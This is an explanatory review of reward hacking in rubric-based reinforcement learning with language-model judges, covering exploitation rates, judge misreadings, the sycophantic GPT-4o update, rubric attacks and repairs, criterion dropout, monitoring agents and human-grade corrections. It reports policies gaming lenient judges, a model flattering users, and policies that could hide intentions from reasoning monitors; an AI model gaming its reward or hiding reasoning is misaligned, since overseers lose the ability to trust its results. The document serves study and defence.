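A rubric score can rise for the wrong reason if the judge credits an answer with something it doesn't contain, or if the judge applies the rubric correctly but the rubric omits something important. A better judge can fix only the first problem, so Mahmoud and colleagues designed an experiment to separate the two.

### Measuring undeserved credit

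The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 12,500 medical prompts and, separately, on about 19,800 science prompts. For each subject, one run used a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) and another used a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). All the criteria had positive weights, so the training reward was the weighted share of criteria that the judge marked as met. The panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the same answers with the same rubrics, but its scores were not used as rewards. Any gap between the two scores therefore comes from the judges, not from the rubrics.

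Every 25 steps, the researchers graded answers to 300 test prompts and noted which criteria the training judge credited now but had not credited at the previous check. The exploitation rate is the share of this new credit that the whole panel rejects:

exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel members reject / weight of all newly credited criteria

Suppose the judge newly credits criteria worth 20 points, and all three panel members reject criteria worth 8 of those points. The rate is then 40%. Credit counts as deserved if even one member accepts the criterion, so the rate is meant to be an underestimate.

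| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

The 65% applies only to the latest credit, not to everything the policy had learned. With the weak judge in medicine, the panel's score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, so the policy improved at first. The panel's score then slipped to 0.36 by step 450, while the training judge's score kept rising. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed much the same increase in the exploitation rate, so the policy's small size doesn't explain the increase.

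HealthBench scores, which GPT-4.1 graded, followed a similar course. With the weak judge, the score rose from 21.4% to 29.3% at step 200, then fell to 27.7% by step 450, losing about a fifth of the gain (the paper's text lists a quarter, but its table lists 19%). With the strong judge, the score peaked at 31.9% and ended at 31.6%.

Ordinary grading errors could account for most of the undeserved credit from the strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B. On the original model's medical answers, the panel credited criteria carrying about 29% of the total weight. At its usual error rates (4.8% of criteria wrongly accepted and 3.2% wrongly rejected), GPT-OSS-120B would credit about 30.6%, and roughly 16% of that credit would be undeserved, close to the observed 15% to 21%. For the weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, the same rough calculation gives 32%, which is not far below its starting rate of 39% but only half its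 final rate. Training evidently made the weak judge's errors more common.

The panel's verdicts can also be wrong. On answers that medical experts had graded, GPT-OSS-120B's macro-F1 of 80.2 was within the panel members' range. These figures give no reason to assume the panel is right when it disagrees with the strong judge, so some of the 15% to 21% may be the panel's mistakes. GPT-4o-mini scored lower, at 76.3. The fall in its policy's HealthBench score is further evidence that the exploitation was real.

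### Three ways to misread a criterion

To find out why judges gave undeserved credit, Mahmoud and colleagues examined all 53,447 cases from the four runs. They found three kinds of misreading. An invented answer to the question about alcohol can illustrate them: "Avoid alcohol while you take this medicine, as the two don't mix well. Ask a pharmacist before you take any other medicines."

| Criterion | Words that a lenient judge accepts | Misreading |
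|---|---|---|
| Tells the patient to avoid alcohol during treatment and for three days afterwards | "Avoid alcohol while you take this medicine" | Part of the criterion counts as the whole |
| States that drinking could cause vomiting | "the two don't mix well" | An implied claim counts as a stated one |
| Warns that some cough syrups contain alcohol | "Ask a pharmacist before you take any other medicines" | A related topic counts as the precise point |

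The answer would get full marks for these three criteria without meeting any of them. A patient who followed it might have a drink the day after finishing the medicine. Once the policy earns full credit for meeting half of the first criterion, it also gets no further reward for learning the other half.

The three misreadings were about equally common, at 36.0%, 34.6% and 29.4% of cases. The most common specific error, at 32.9% of cases, was accepting one part of a criterion and ignoring another, even though the grading instructions told the judges to require every part. The weak judge made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but the proportions were nearly the same for both and barely changed during training. These figures depend on language models at every step, since GPT-5.4 described each error from the judges' explanations and a smaller model sorted the descriptions.

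### When the grading is accurate and the answer is worse

Training with the strong judge did not produce answers that the panel judged better overall, which suggests that misreadings were not the only problem. The panel's three models compared the trained model with the original on 500 medical prompts. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of the prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they judged overall quality without a rubric.

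The rubric-free judges also scored each answer from 1 to 7 on five qualities and overall. The table gives average scores before and after training, for prompts like those used in training and for HealthBench.

| Quality | Test prompts, before | Test prompts, after | HealthBench, before | HealthBench, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | 4.60 | 5.44 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | 4.78 | 4.36 |
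| Concision | 5.71 | 2.80 | 5.42 | 4.04 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | 5.82 | 5.56 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | 5.11 | 5.14 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | 4.64 | 4.41 |

Only completeness clearly improved. Mahmoud and colleagues attribute this to the mix of criteria in the rubrics. They had a model sort 12,956 criteria and found that those rewarding an answer for containing something made up 90.2% of the weight, while those penalising errors or unwanted content made up only 8.6%. A rubric writer can easily list twenty facts that a good answer should mention, but not every false or irrelevant statement that a model might add.

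After training, the answers met 42.5% of the criteria for including something, up from 27.6%. The largest gain was in safety disclaimers, which rose from 25.6% to 60.4% and are easy to add to any medical answer. The share of criteria met for avoiding something fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. The answers also became nearly three times as long. As answers met more of the criteria for including something, they tended to make more claims, including more false ones, but the share that were false hardly changed. The extra errors therefore probably came from making more claims, rather than from each claim being less accurate.

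The reversal was weaker on HealthBench, where criteria about avoiding something carry 22.5% of the weight. In comparisons with a clear majority verdict both with and without the rubric, judges without the rubric preferred the original model 57% of the time. The weaker reversal fits the explanation, but the two sets also differ in their prompts and in who wrote the criteria. Mahmoud and colleagues use a rising HealthBench score to confirm the benefit of the strong judge, but the 57% figure suggests that such a rise is weak evidence of better answers.

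A better judge reduced the harm. In medicine, overall quality as scored by GPT-5.4 fell by 2.26 points after training with the weak judge and by 0.95 after training with the strong one. In science, the declines were 1.65 and 0.31. Even the science model trained with the strong judge won only 37.6% of its rubric-free comparisons with the original model.

### Could the rubric-free judges be wrong?

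All of this assumes that the rubric-free verdicts reflect quality, but the judges' instructions give a reason to doubt it. Under those instructions, an answer with many items and several errors should score below a shorter answer that is fully accurate. Two of the five qualities, concision and relevance, also penalise extra material. The judges may therefore have preferred the original model partly because their instructions favoured short answers.

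The panel's agreement with human experts doesn't show whether a higher score means a better answer, because the experts graded single criteria and not whole answers. Models grade single criteria fairly well. In *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark of professional reasoning, GPT-4.1 agreed with experts about as well as experts agreed with each other (a kappa of 0.61, against 0.59). Results for broader medical judgements are less encouraging. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a study in which ratings from more than 400 physicians differed substantially from those of AI evaluators. It also cites a study in which the best of five judges matched clinicians on only some of eleven criteria, and combining the judges helped little.

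Each of the three judges on the panel preferred the original model on 68% to 73% of prompts, but agreement among model judges is weak support for that preference. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) reports that clarifying a rubric made judges agree more with one another without making them agree more with people.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) offers a partial defence of such judges. In its experiment, a stronger judge's scores rose, peaked and then fell while the training reward kept rising. A constant bias in the judge would shift the whole curve up or down but not bend it. The paper acknowledges that this doesn't rule out errors that change with the policy. A bias against long answers is that kind of error, because answers get longer during training and the penalty would grow with them.

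*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* provides better evidence. It uses criteria that physicians wrote and that were not used in training. These criteria test whether an answer gets the main decision right for the user, such as by stating clearly that the user needs emergency care. After rubric training, Qwen3-4B's score on the ordinary HealthBench criteria rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on the physicians' criteria fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The trained model answered "My baby has a fever" with more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case. A language model (DeepSeek-V4-Pro) still applied the criteria, but they don't include a general instruction to prefer short answers.

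The same study gave two judges pairs of answers without any rubric. The table shows how often each preferred the untrained model, in percent.

| Subject | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.6-luna |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 65.7 | 93.6 |
| Science | 1.2 | 90.3 |
| Dialogue | 24.3 | 44.9 |
| Writing | 0.0 | 1.4 |

In science, whether the trained model's answers count as better depends entirely on the judge, so a rubric-free judge can't be treated as a neutral measure of quality. In writing, both judges almost always preferred the trained model, so rubric training doesn't make answers worse in every field. In medicine, the results from the physicians' criteria and both judges are in the same direction as those from Mahmoud and colleagues' panel, so the decline is probably real. Its size is uncertain because neither study had physicians compare the trained and untrained models' answers.

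### Missing criteria and the way points add up

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* instead attributes the decline to adding up points, which lets easy items offset a missed decision. To show this, the researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and measured how the reward changed. Rewording alone changed the reward by about one point.

| Edit to the answer | Change in reward (points) |
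|---|---|
| Name a specific item without analysing it | +7.3 |
| Recommend an unnecessary high-risk test | +0.3 |
| Delete the most important advice | −0.9 |

A policy could drop the key advice, mention one more item and get a higher score. An unnecessary test doesn't lower the score because no criterion forbids it, and Mahmoud and colleagues describe this kind of gap.

Giving credit only for complete groups of the same criteria recovered about a third of the model's loss on the physicians' criteria, and having the judge score the whole list at once recovered nearly 40%. Shortening the answers by 42% made almost no difference, so length alone doesn't explain the loss. How points are combined clearly matters, but most of the loss remained after either change. Missing criteria may explain part of the rest.

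Mahmoud and colleagues' evidence on missing criteria is only correlational. In *Eat Your Precision*, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested the explanation by changing the reward. They trained the same starting model on the same collection of medical prompts. With the usual rubric reward, the trained model won only 10.6% of comparisons against its original version. When the reward also required each sentence to be necessary and factually correct, the trained model met a similar share of the rubric and won 68.0%. This supports the idea that the usual reward leaves out something important. However, they used Mahmoud and colleagues' rubric-free instructions with GPT-5.4 as the judge, so their result has the same possible bias toward short answers.

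### Rubrics that reward an unsupported claim

A rubric can also contain a wrong criterion, and the risk grows when models write the rubrics, as they often do for training. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 169 tasks that can't be answered honestly in the way requested. Each task combines a few documents with a demand for a firm conclusion that they don't support. A separate certificate, which the rubric's author never sees, lists what an honest answer must acknowledge and which claims it must not make.

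One task requires a single probability that ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes. The documents report no trials on preventing infection, and only very uncertain evidence about hospital patients. Claude Sonnet wrote a rubric that awarded 20 points for the answer 0.0% on the grounds that no trials existed, though a lack of trials doesn't make the probability zero. An answer of 0.0% scored 100 out of 100, while an answer explaining that the documents gave no such probability scored 36.

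The full test has four steps:

1. A model writes a rubric from the question and the documents, without any hint that the task is impossible.
2. Claude Opus 5 reads the rubric and writes an answer meant to score as highly as possible, honest or not.
3. Claude Haiku 4.5 uses the rubric to score this answer and a prepared honest one.
4. Claude Opus 5 checks the first answer against the certificate.

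A rubric counts as exploited if the first answer violates the certificate and scores at least as high as the honest one. On 150 tasks, between 8% and 26% of the rubrics were exploited, depending on which of eleven models wrote them. On 45 tasks chosen for their difficulty, the range was 36% to 98%. Rubrics made directly from the certificates were never exploited on those 45 tasks, partly because the same certificates defined what counted as a violation.

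More detailed rubrics weren't necessarily harder to exploit. On the difficult tasks, a crude rubric that rewarded decisive, well-cited answers was exploited 64% of the time, and rubrics from seven of the eleven models were exploited more often. Qin and colleagues suggest that an attacker can learn from a specific criterion exactly which unsupported claim to make. Asking for rubrics that reward faithful use of the evidence lowered the rate for all three models tested, but it stayed between 22% and 49%.

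The rates depend heavily on the model that checks for violations. The researchers changed only this checker and reused the same 45 rubrics, answers and scores. Claude Opus 5 found exploitation in 33% of cases, Gemini 3.8 Flash in 67% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 76%. One of the researchers had agreed with Claude's verdicts on 38 of 40 other answers, but that doesn't establish which checker was right in these cases. The test shows that generated rubrics can reward false claims, but not how often they do.

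An attacker who reads the rubric is also a harsher test than ordinary use. On 18 of the difficult tasks, Qin and colleagues had Claude Sonnet write five answers to each without seeing the rubric, and picked the one that scored highest. For 13 tasks, at least one of the answers was honest, and the top-scoring answer was never dishonest. For the other five tasks, none of the answers was honest. Best-of-five selection is much weaker optimization than reinforcement learning, though, and the researchers didn't train a policy with these rubrics.

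### The GPT-4o update

A missing criterion also affected a public product. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI finished the release on April 25 and began withdrawing it three days later. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes how the update passed the company's checks.

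In the new training, OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Although people rather than a model give these ratings, they pose the same problem, because users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which had each seemed beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward that had kept sycophancy in check. Its first explanation, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), was that it had given too much weight to short-term feedback.

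Before the release, OpenAI's automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. None of the evaluations required for release measured sycophancy. The user trial couldn't make up for that omission because it relied partly on the same kind of ratings as the new reward. Some expert testers, who judged the model by talking to it, said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive evaluation and trial results, and later called this the wrong decision.

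The explanation is OpenAI's early assessment and doesn't include tests of each change in isolation, so we don't know how much the ratings contributed to the problem. OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and let testers' concerns block a release even when the measurements look good. Letting testers' concerns block a release is more useful than adding sycophancy tests for catching a failure that nobody has thought to measure.

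## What makes a grader's feedback harder to exploit?

OpenAI's testers felt that something was off with GPT-4o only after its training was over. Developers can act earlier by testing the grader and its rubric before training and by changing what they reward during training. No remedy tested so far stops exploitation completely, so developers also need ways to detect it and a final test not used in training.

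### Testing a judge on the policy's own answers

A judge's errors matter only on answers the policy will write. Before choosing their training judges, Mahmoud and colleagues therefore had the untrained policy answer 1,000 medical and 1,000 science prompts, and compared each candidate judge's verdicts with the panel's. GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited 10.3% of all criteria in medicine and 19.8% in science. When training began, the policy also exploited this judge at a higher rate in science (63%) than in medicine (39%). GPT-OSS-120B showed the same pattern on a smaller scale. For both judges, the audit indicated which subject would be more vulnerable, but two judges are too few to establish a rule.

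An audit can also save money by identifying a smaller grader that agrees with the panel almost as often as a larger one. GPT-OSS-20B agreed with the panel on 90.4% of medical and 90.8% of science verdicts, within two points of the much larger GPT-OSS-120B, though none of the four main training runs used the smaller model.

An untrained policy seldom writes exploits, so its ordinary answers won't reveal every weakness in the grader. Developers can also test the grader with empty answers, false claims about the rules, and pairs of answers that differ only in order or length. They can rank the flaws they find by exposure, which depends partly on how often the policy writes each pattern, and fix the highest first. These tests don't cover exploits that nobody has thought of.

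### Attacking a rubric and repairing it

A language model can search for some of those unknown exploits. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, describe a loop, RubricArmor, that attacks a rubric before any policy trains on it:

1. An attacker model writes an answer that should meet every criterion but fail the task, and names the defect.
2. The grader scores the answer. The attack continues only if the answer gets full marks.
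3. A quality judge, which sees neither the rubric nor the score, checks that the defect is real and serious.
4. A repair model revises the rubric. The revision stands only if the bad answer now fails at least one criterion and a reviewing model finds the other valid criteria intact.

The loop runs for up to seven rounds but stops after three in a row without an accepted revision. In one example, a rubric about the capital of France checks only for "Paris", so an answer that places Paris in Asia gets full marks until the repair adds a check on location.

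To measure rubric quality, the researchers tested how often a rubric gave the better of two answers the higher score. Averaged over nine sets of pairs, repaired rubrics did so 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for unrepaired rubrics and 74.0% for the best competing method. When the attacker only described possible defects instead of writing out the bad answer, accuracy was 71.7%, and on two of the nine sets it fell below that of the unrepaired rubrics, possibly because some repairs penalised good answers. The rubrics hardly grew (from 4.4 to 4.7 criteria on one benchmark), so most of the improvement came from better criteria.

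The repaired rubrics also worked better as rewards when Yang and colleagues trained three small Qwen models on 2,000 real user requests. The table shows the results for the seven-billion-parameter model.

| Training | AlpacaEval win rate, adjusted for length (%) | HealthBench-Hard score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.9 | 28.9 |
| Unrepaired rubrics | 30.2 | 29.6 |
| Repaired rubrics | 33.6 | 32.2 |

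HealthBench-Hard is a difficult subset of HealthBench, and training did not use its physician-written criteria. The researchers call the results indirect evidence that the repairs reduce reward hacking. A direct test would track a held-out score through a long training run to see whether it still falls. GPT-4.1 graded these tests and the smaller GPT-4.1-mini gave the rewards, so the two may share errors.

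The method needs many model calls for each rubric, but developers only have to run it once per rubric. The larger limitation is that the same model serves as attacker, quality judge and repairer. If that model lacks the information that patients must avoid alcohol for three days after finishing a certain medicine, it won't detect that the rubric leaves this out.

### Changing the criteria and combining graders

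Some methods revise the rubric during training. Yang and colleagues describe one that compares the policy's current answers with reference answers and turns the differences into new criteria, and another that trains a model that writes rubrics alongside the policy. If a medical policy began to end every answer with a page of disclaimers, the first method could add a criterion against padding.

Updating a grader or its rubric during training addresses only behaviour that has already appeared, and it adds work to every round. Blocking one exploit may also achieve little, since the policies that Lyu and colleagues trained soon found another. The best support for updating comes from Ye and Benton, whose story-writing policy reached the top score only with graders that had learned from its newer answers. A changing rubric makes the training curve hard to interpret, since a steady score on stricter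 criteria may be an improvement, so developers need a fixed rubric to measure progress.

Combining several graders makes it harder for the policy to exploit a flaw in one of them. Suppose three judges each accept 10% of bad answers and reject 10% of good ones, and their errors are independent. A majority vote reduces both rates to 2.8%. Requiring all three to accept an answer reduces false positives to 0.1% but raises false negatives to 27.1%. This stricter rule may be better for training when the false negatives are random, because random false negatives mostly slow learning. But if the judges reject good answers for being unusual, the rule pushes the policy towards conventional ones.

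Neither rule helps against a flaw that all three judges share. *Rubric Dropout* reviews research on ensembles of reward models. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, for example, state in the title of their 2024 paper that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". Three judges of the same size also use three times as much compute as one.

### Dropping criteria at random

*Rubric Dropout* proposes a way to vary the reward with less computation, based on a standard technique that switches off random parts of a neural network during training. At each step, it leaves a random share of each rubric's criteria out of the reward, always keeping at least three. Suppose a policy has learned that a tidy bulleted summary earns the point for being "well organised" on every prompt. If that criterion counts only half the time, the habit earns reward less reliably. GRPO compares answers to the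 same prompt with one another, so the method scores them all on the same reduced rubric. The judge still grades the full rubric in one call, so the method adds no judging computation.

Randomly dropping criteria affects narrow tricks more than broad improvements. Suppose two answers each score four points above their group's average, one because of a single criterion worth four points and the other because of four criteria worth one point each. If each criterion has an even chance of counting, both leads average two points. But the first lead is always either zero or four (a standard deviation of 2), while the second is usually between one and three (a standard deviation of 1). The policy therefore gets a noisier signal for the narrow answer, which should slow its learning of that trick. The paper offers this as intuition, not as an established mechanism.

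GPT-4o-mini gave the rewards in the experiments, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded answers to held-out prompts every 20 steps. The table gives Sonnet's scores for Qwen3-8B, in percent.

| Held-out test | Criteria dropped | Best score in training | Average score, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench-Hard | None | 31.2 | 28.2 |
| HealthBench-Hard | About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 |
| HealthBench-Hard | About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 |
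| ResearchQA | None | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| ResearchQA | About 30% | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| ResearchQA | About 50% | 69.8 | 57.4 |

The paper recommends dropping 30% to 50% of the criteria. Dropping 60% gave a slightly lower score than dropping none, perhaps because the remaining criteria no longer covered everything a good answer needs. Across three model sizes, the largest gains in the late average were 3 percentage points on HealthBench-Hard and 7 on ResearchQA, a test of answers to scholarly questions.

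The 3-point gain did not appear in a second run. The four-billion-parameter model first averaged 26.2 with 50% dropout and 23.2 without, but a second run with 50% dropout, reported in the paper's appendix, averaged 23.1. Nearly all the other settings had only one run. The larger model's gains on ResearchQA, 6.4 and 7.0 points, are about twice the difference between the two runs with 50% dropout, which makes them harder to attribute to chance.

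Rubrics often contain overlapping criteria, which makes dropout less effective. If two criteria test the same thing and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, both disappear only a quarter of the time. A variant called Block Dropout removes similar criteria together, and it beat ordinary dropout by 0.8 to 2.8 points in six comparisons. The 2.8-point gain is over the weaker of two repeated runs, and Block Dropout would have been slightly behind the stronger one.

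Dropout also doesn't help against an exploit that makes the judge accept every criterion, such as an invented platform rule. It slowed the decline in held-out scores but didn't prevent it. On ResearchQA, the two dropout runs in the table still lost 16 to 18 points between their peaks and step 600. Knowing when to stop would have helped more than dropout here, because the ordinary run scored 67.5 at its peak near step 200, about ten points above the late average with dropout.

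### Telling when to stop

Regular grading by a stronger judge can show when to stop, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 cost about 20 times as much as the training judge. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that needs no outside judge, which they call the self-internalization gap. It measures how much less likely the policy finds its rubric-guided answers when the rubric is removed from its prompt:

1. Put the rubric in the policy's prompt and sample ten answers to each of 300 test questions.
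2. Compute the average log-probability per token (a word or piece of a word) that the policy gives these answers with the rubric in view.
3. Compute it again for the same answers without the rubric.
4. Subtract the first average from the second.

If the average log-probability per token is −0.9 with the rubric and −1.2 without it, the gap is −0.3, so each token is typically about 74% as likely without the rubric (e^−0.3). At a gap of −0.1, the figure is 90%. As the gap approaches zero, the policy writes much the same way with or without the rubric. One plausible reason the signal works is that tricks aimed at the judge don't bring the policy's ordinary answers any closer to its rubric-guided ones.

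In each of the four main runs, the gap's correlation with the reference panel's reward was between 0.91 and 0.97. With the weak judge, the gap came closest to zero in the middle of training and then levelled off or widened. The training reward kept rising until the end or close to it, so it couldn't be used to decide when to stop. A developer could keep the checkpoint where the gap is closest to zero, which in every run was within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's reward.

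The correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because any two curves that rise and then flatten will correlate strongly. The timing of the peaks is better evidence, but 100 steps is a wide margin when the weak judge's medical policy reached its best HealthBench score at step 200. The gap also tracks success on the rubric, so it doesn't measure what the rubric leaves out. In the medical run with the strong judge, the gap kept improving to the end, although judges without the rubric mostly preferred the original model.

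To find out which habit the policy has learned, someone or something has to read its answers. Wang and colleagues built an agent that does this using training logs. It sees the prompts, rubrics, answers and total scores, but not the separate bonus that CHERRL, their test environment, adds for a chosen feature. The agent compares early answers with late ones, guesses what has changed, counts how often the feature appears, and narrows down the training step at which it became established. The table compares the best version's estimates with the reference steps.

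| Task and rewarded feature | Reference step | Agent's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct, self-praise | 478 | 482 |
| VerInstruct, chosen words | 116 | 132 |
| VerInstruct, three-part layout | 301 | 383 |
| HealthBench, chosen words | 91 | 86 |
| HealthBench, warm closing | 68 | 75 |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 460 | 454 |

The errors total 120 steps, 82 of them from the three-part layout, which spread so gradually that its reference step is uncertain. Claude Code, a general coding agent, also detected all six exploits with each of four underlying models, but its total errors ranged from 198 to 420 steps. Two simpler monitors that examined each step separately missed three of the six, even when one of them could see the scores. A single warm closing looks harmless, and the problem becomes visible only when nearly every answer has one.

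All six runs contained an exploit, so these results don't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm. Each run also had a single planted bias, which is easier to spot than a real one. In a live run, the agent would have fewer late answers to compare with the early ones.

Monitors can also read a policy's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. As of September 2026, OpenAI's practice is to keep this reasoning from graders during reinforcement learning, because a policy rewarded for acceptable-looking reasoning could learn to hide its real intentions.

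### Why the training judge should not certify the result

*LLM-Judge-as-a-System*, a position paper by Dietz on search and question-answering systems, explains how a judge can lose its validity. Researchers first show that a judge agrees with people about existing systems. Developers then build the judge into new systems, to rank documents or select training data. The new systems produce what the judge approves of, so the earlier agreement no longer shows that its scores are right. In Dietz's deliberately absurd example, the 20 documents that a keyword search ranks highest count by definition as the relevant ones, so that search gets a perfect score.

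Dietz accepts that using a judge inside a system often brings real improvements, which human assessors confirm. But it is a mistake to measure those improvements with the same judge. A judge from another company is a better choice, though it may share the first one's errors. Shared errors may explain why gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1 both gave high scores to the same deceptive answers.

The University of New Hampshire's *When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component* goes further and argues that ensembles, varied prompts and judges from different families all fail as safeguards, because developers can train against any of them. That claim is too strong if a developer keeps one judge out of training. But keeping it out takes discipline, because a developer who tries 50 training recipes and keeps the one that the held-out judge scores highest has begun to optimise for that judge too.

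Both texts conclude that only human judgement stays outside the system, but it can also enter the training loop, through reward models or, as with GPT-4o, through users' thumbs-up ratings. Human grades protect the test when they are new and nobody has trained on them. Dietz asks for new grades in every evaluation cycle, given to the systems in use at the time.

### Correcting a judge's average with human grades

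People can't grade everything, but a modest sample of their grades can correct a judge's average score. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) analyses a method called prediction-powered inference. The judge grades a large set of answers, and both the judge and people grade a smaller random sample:

corrected pass rate = judge's pass rate on the large set − average of (judge's grade − human grade) on the small sample

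Suppose a judge passes 80% of 2,000 answers. On 200 others that people also grade, it passes 36 that people fail and fails 6 that people pass. Its pass rate on those 200 is too high by (36 − 6)/200, or 15 points, so the corrected rate for the 2,000 is 65%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* proves that this estimate is unbiased, meaning it is right on average however lenient or strict the judge is.

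The estimate's variance has two parts:

variance = p(1 − p)/n + (d − b²)/m

Here p is the judge's pass rate, n is the size of the large set, m is the size of the human-graded sample, d is the share of answers on which the judge and the human graders disagree, and b is the judge's average excess. The next table gives the formula's results for this judge and for a more accurate one, which wrongly passes 12 of the 200 answers and wrongly fails 2.

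| | Lenient judge | More accurate judge |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's pass rate | 80% | 80% |
| Average excess | 15 points | 5 points |
| Corrected pass rate | 65% | 75% |
| 95% margin of error | ±6.3 points | ±4.0 points |
| Margin from the 200 human grades alone | ±6.6 points | ±6.0 points |

The lenient judge adds almost no information to the 200 human grades. Combining those grades with the more accurate judge gives the same precision as about 450 human grades alone. The correction removes a bad judge's bias, but it saves human work only if the judge is fairly accurate.

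The human-graded sample also has to come from the model under test. Suppose the lenient judge passed 60% of answers before training, when 55% deserved to pass, and 80% after training, when 65% did. A developer who reused the old 5-point correction after training would report 75%, 10 points too high. Exploitation makes this mistake likely because it increases how much the judge overestimates the pass rate.

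Most versions of the method also assume that earlier results don't influence which answers go to human graders. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) extends the method to rankings where they do, for example when evaluators send graders more comparisons between nearly tied models.

The correction applies to an average and can't show which of the 2,000 answers the judge got wrong, so it doesn't fix the individual rewards that a policy trains on. It also treats the human grades as correct. If the graders overlook an invented dose, the corrected score won't reflect that error either.
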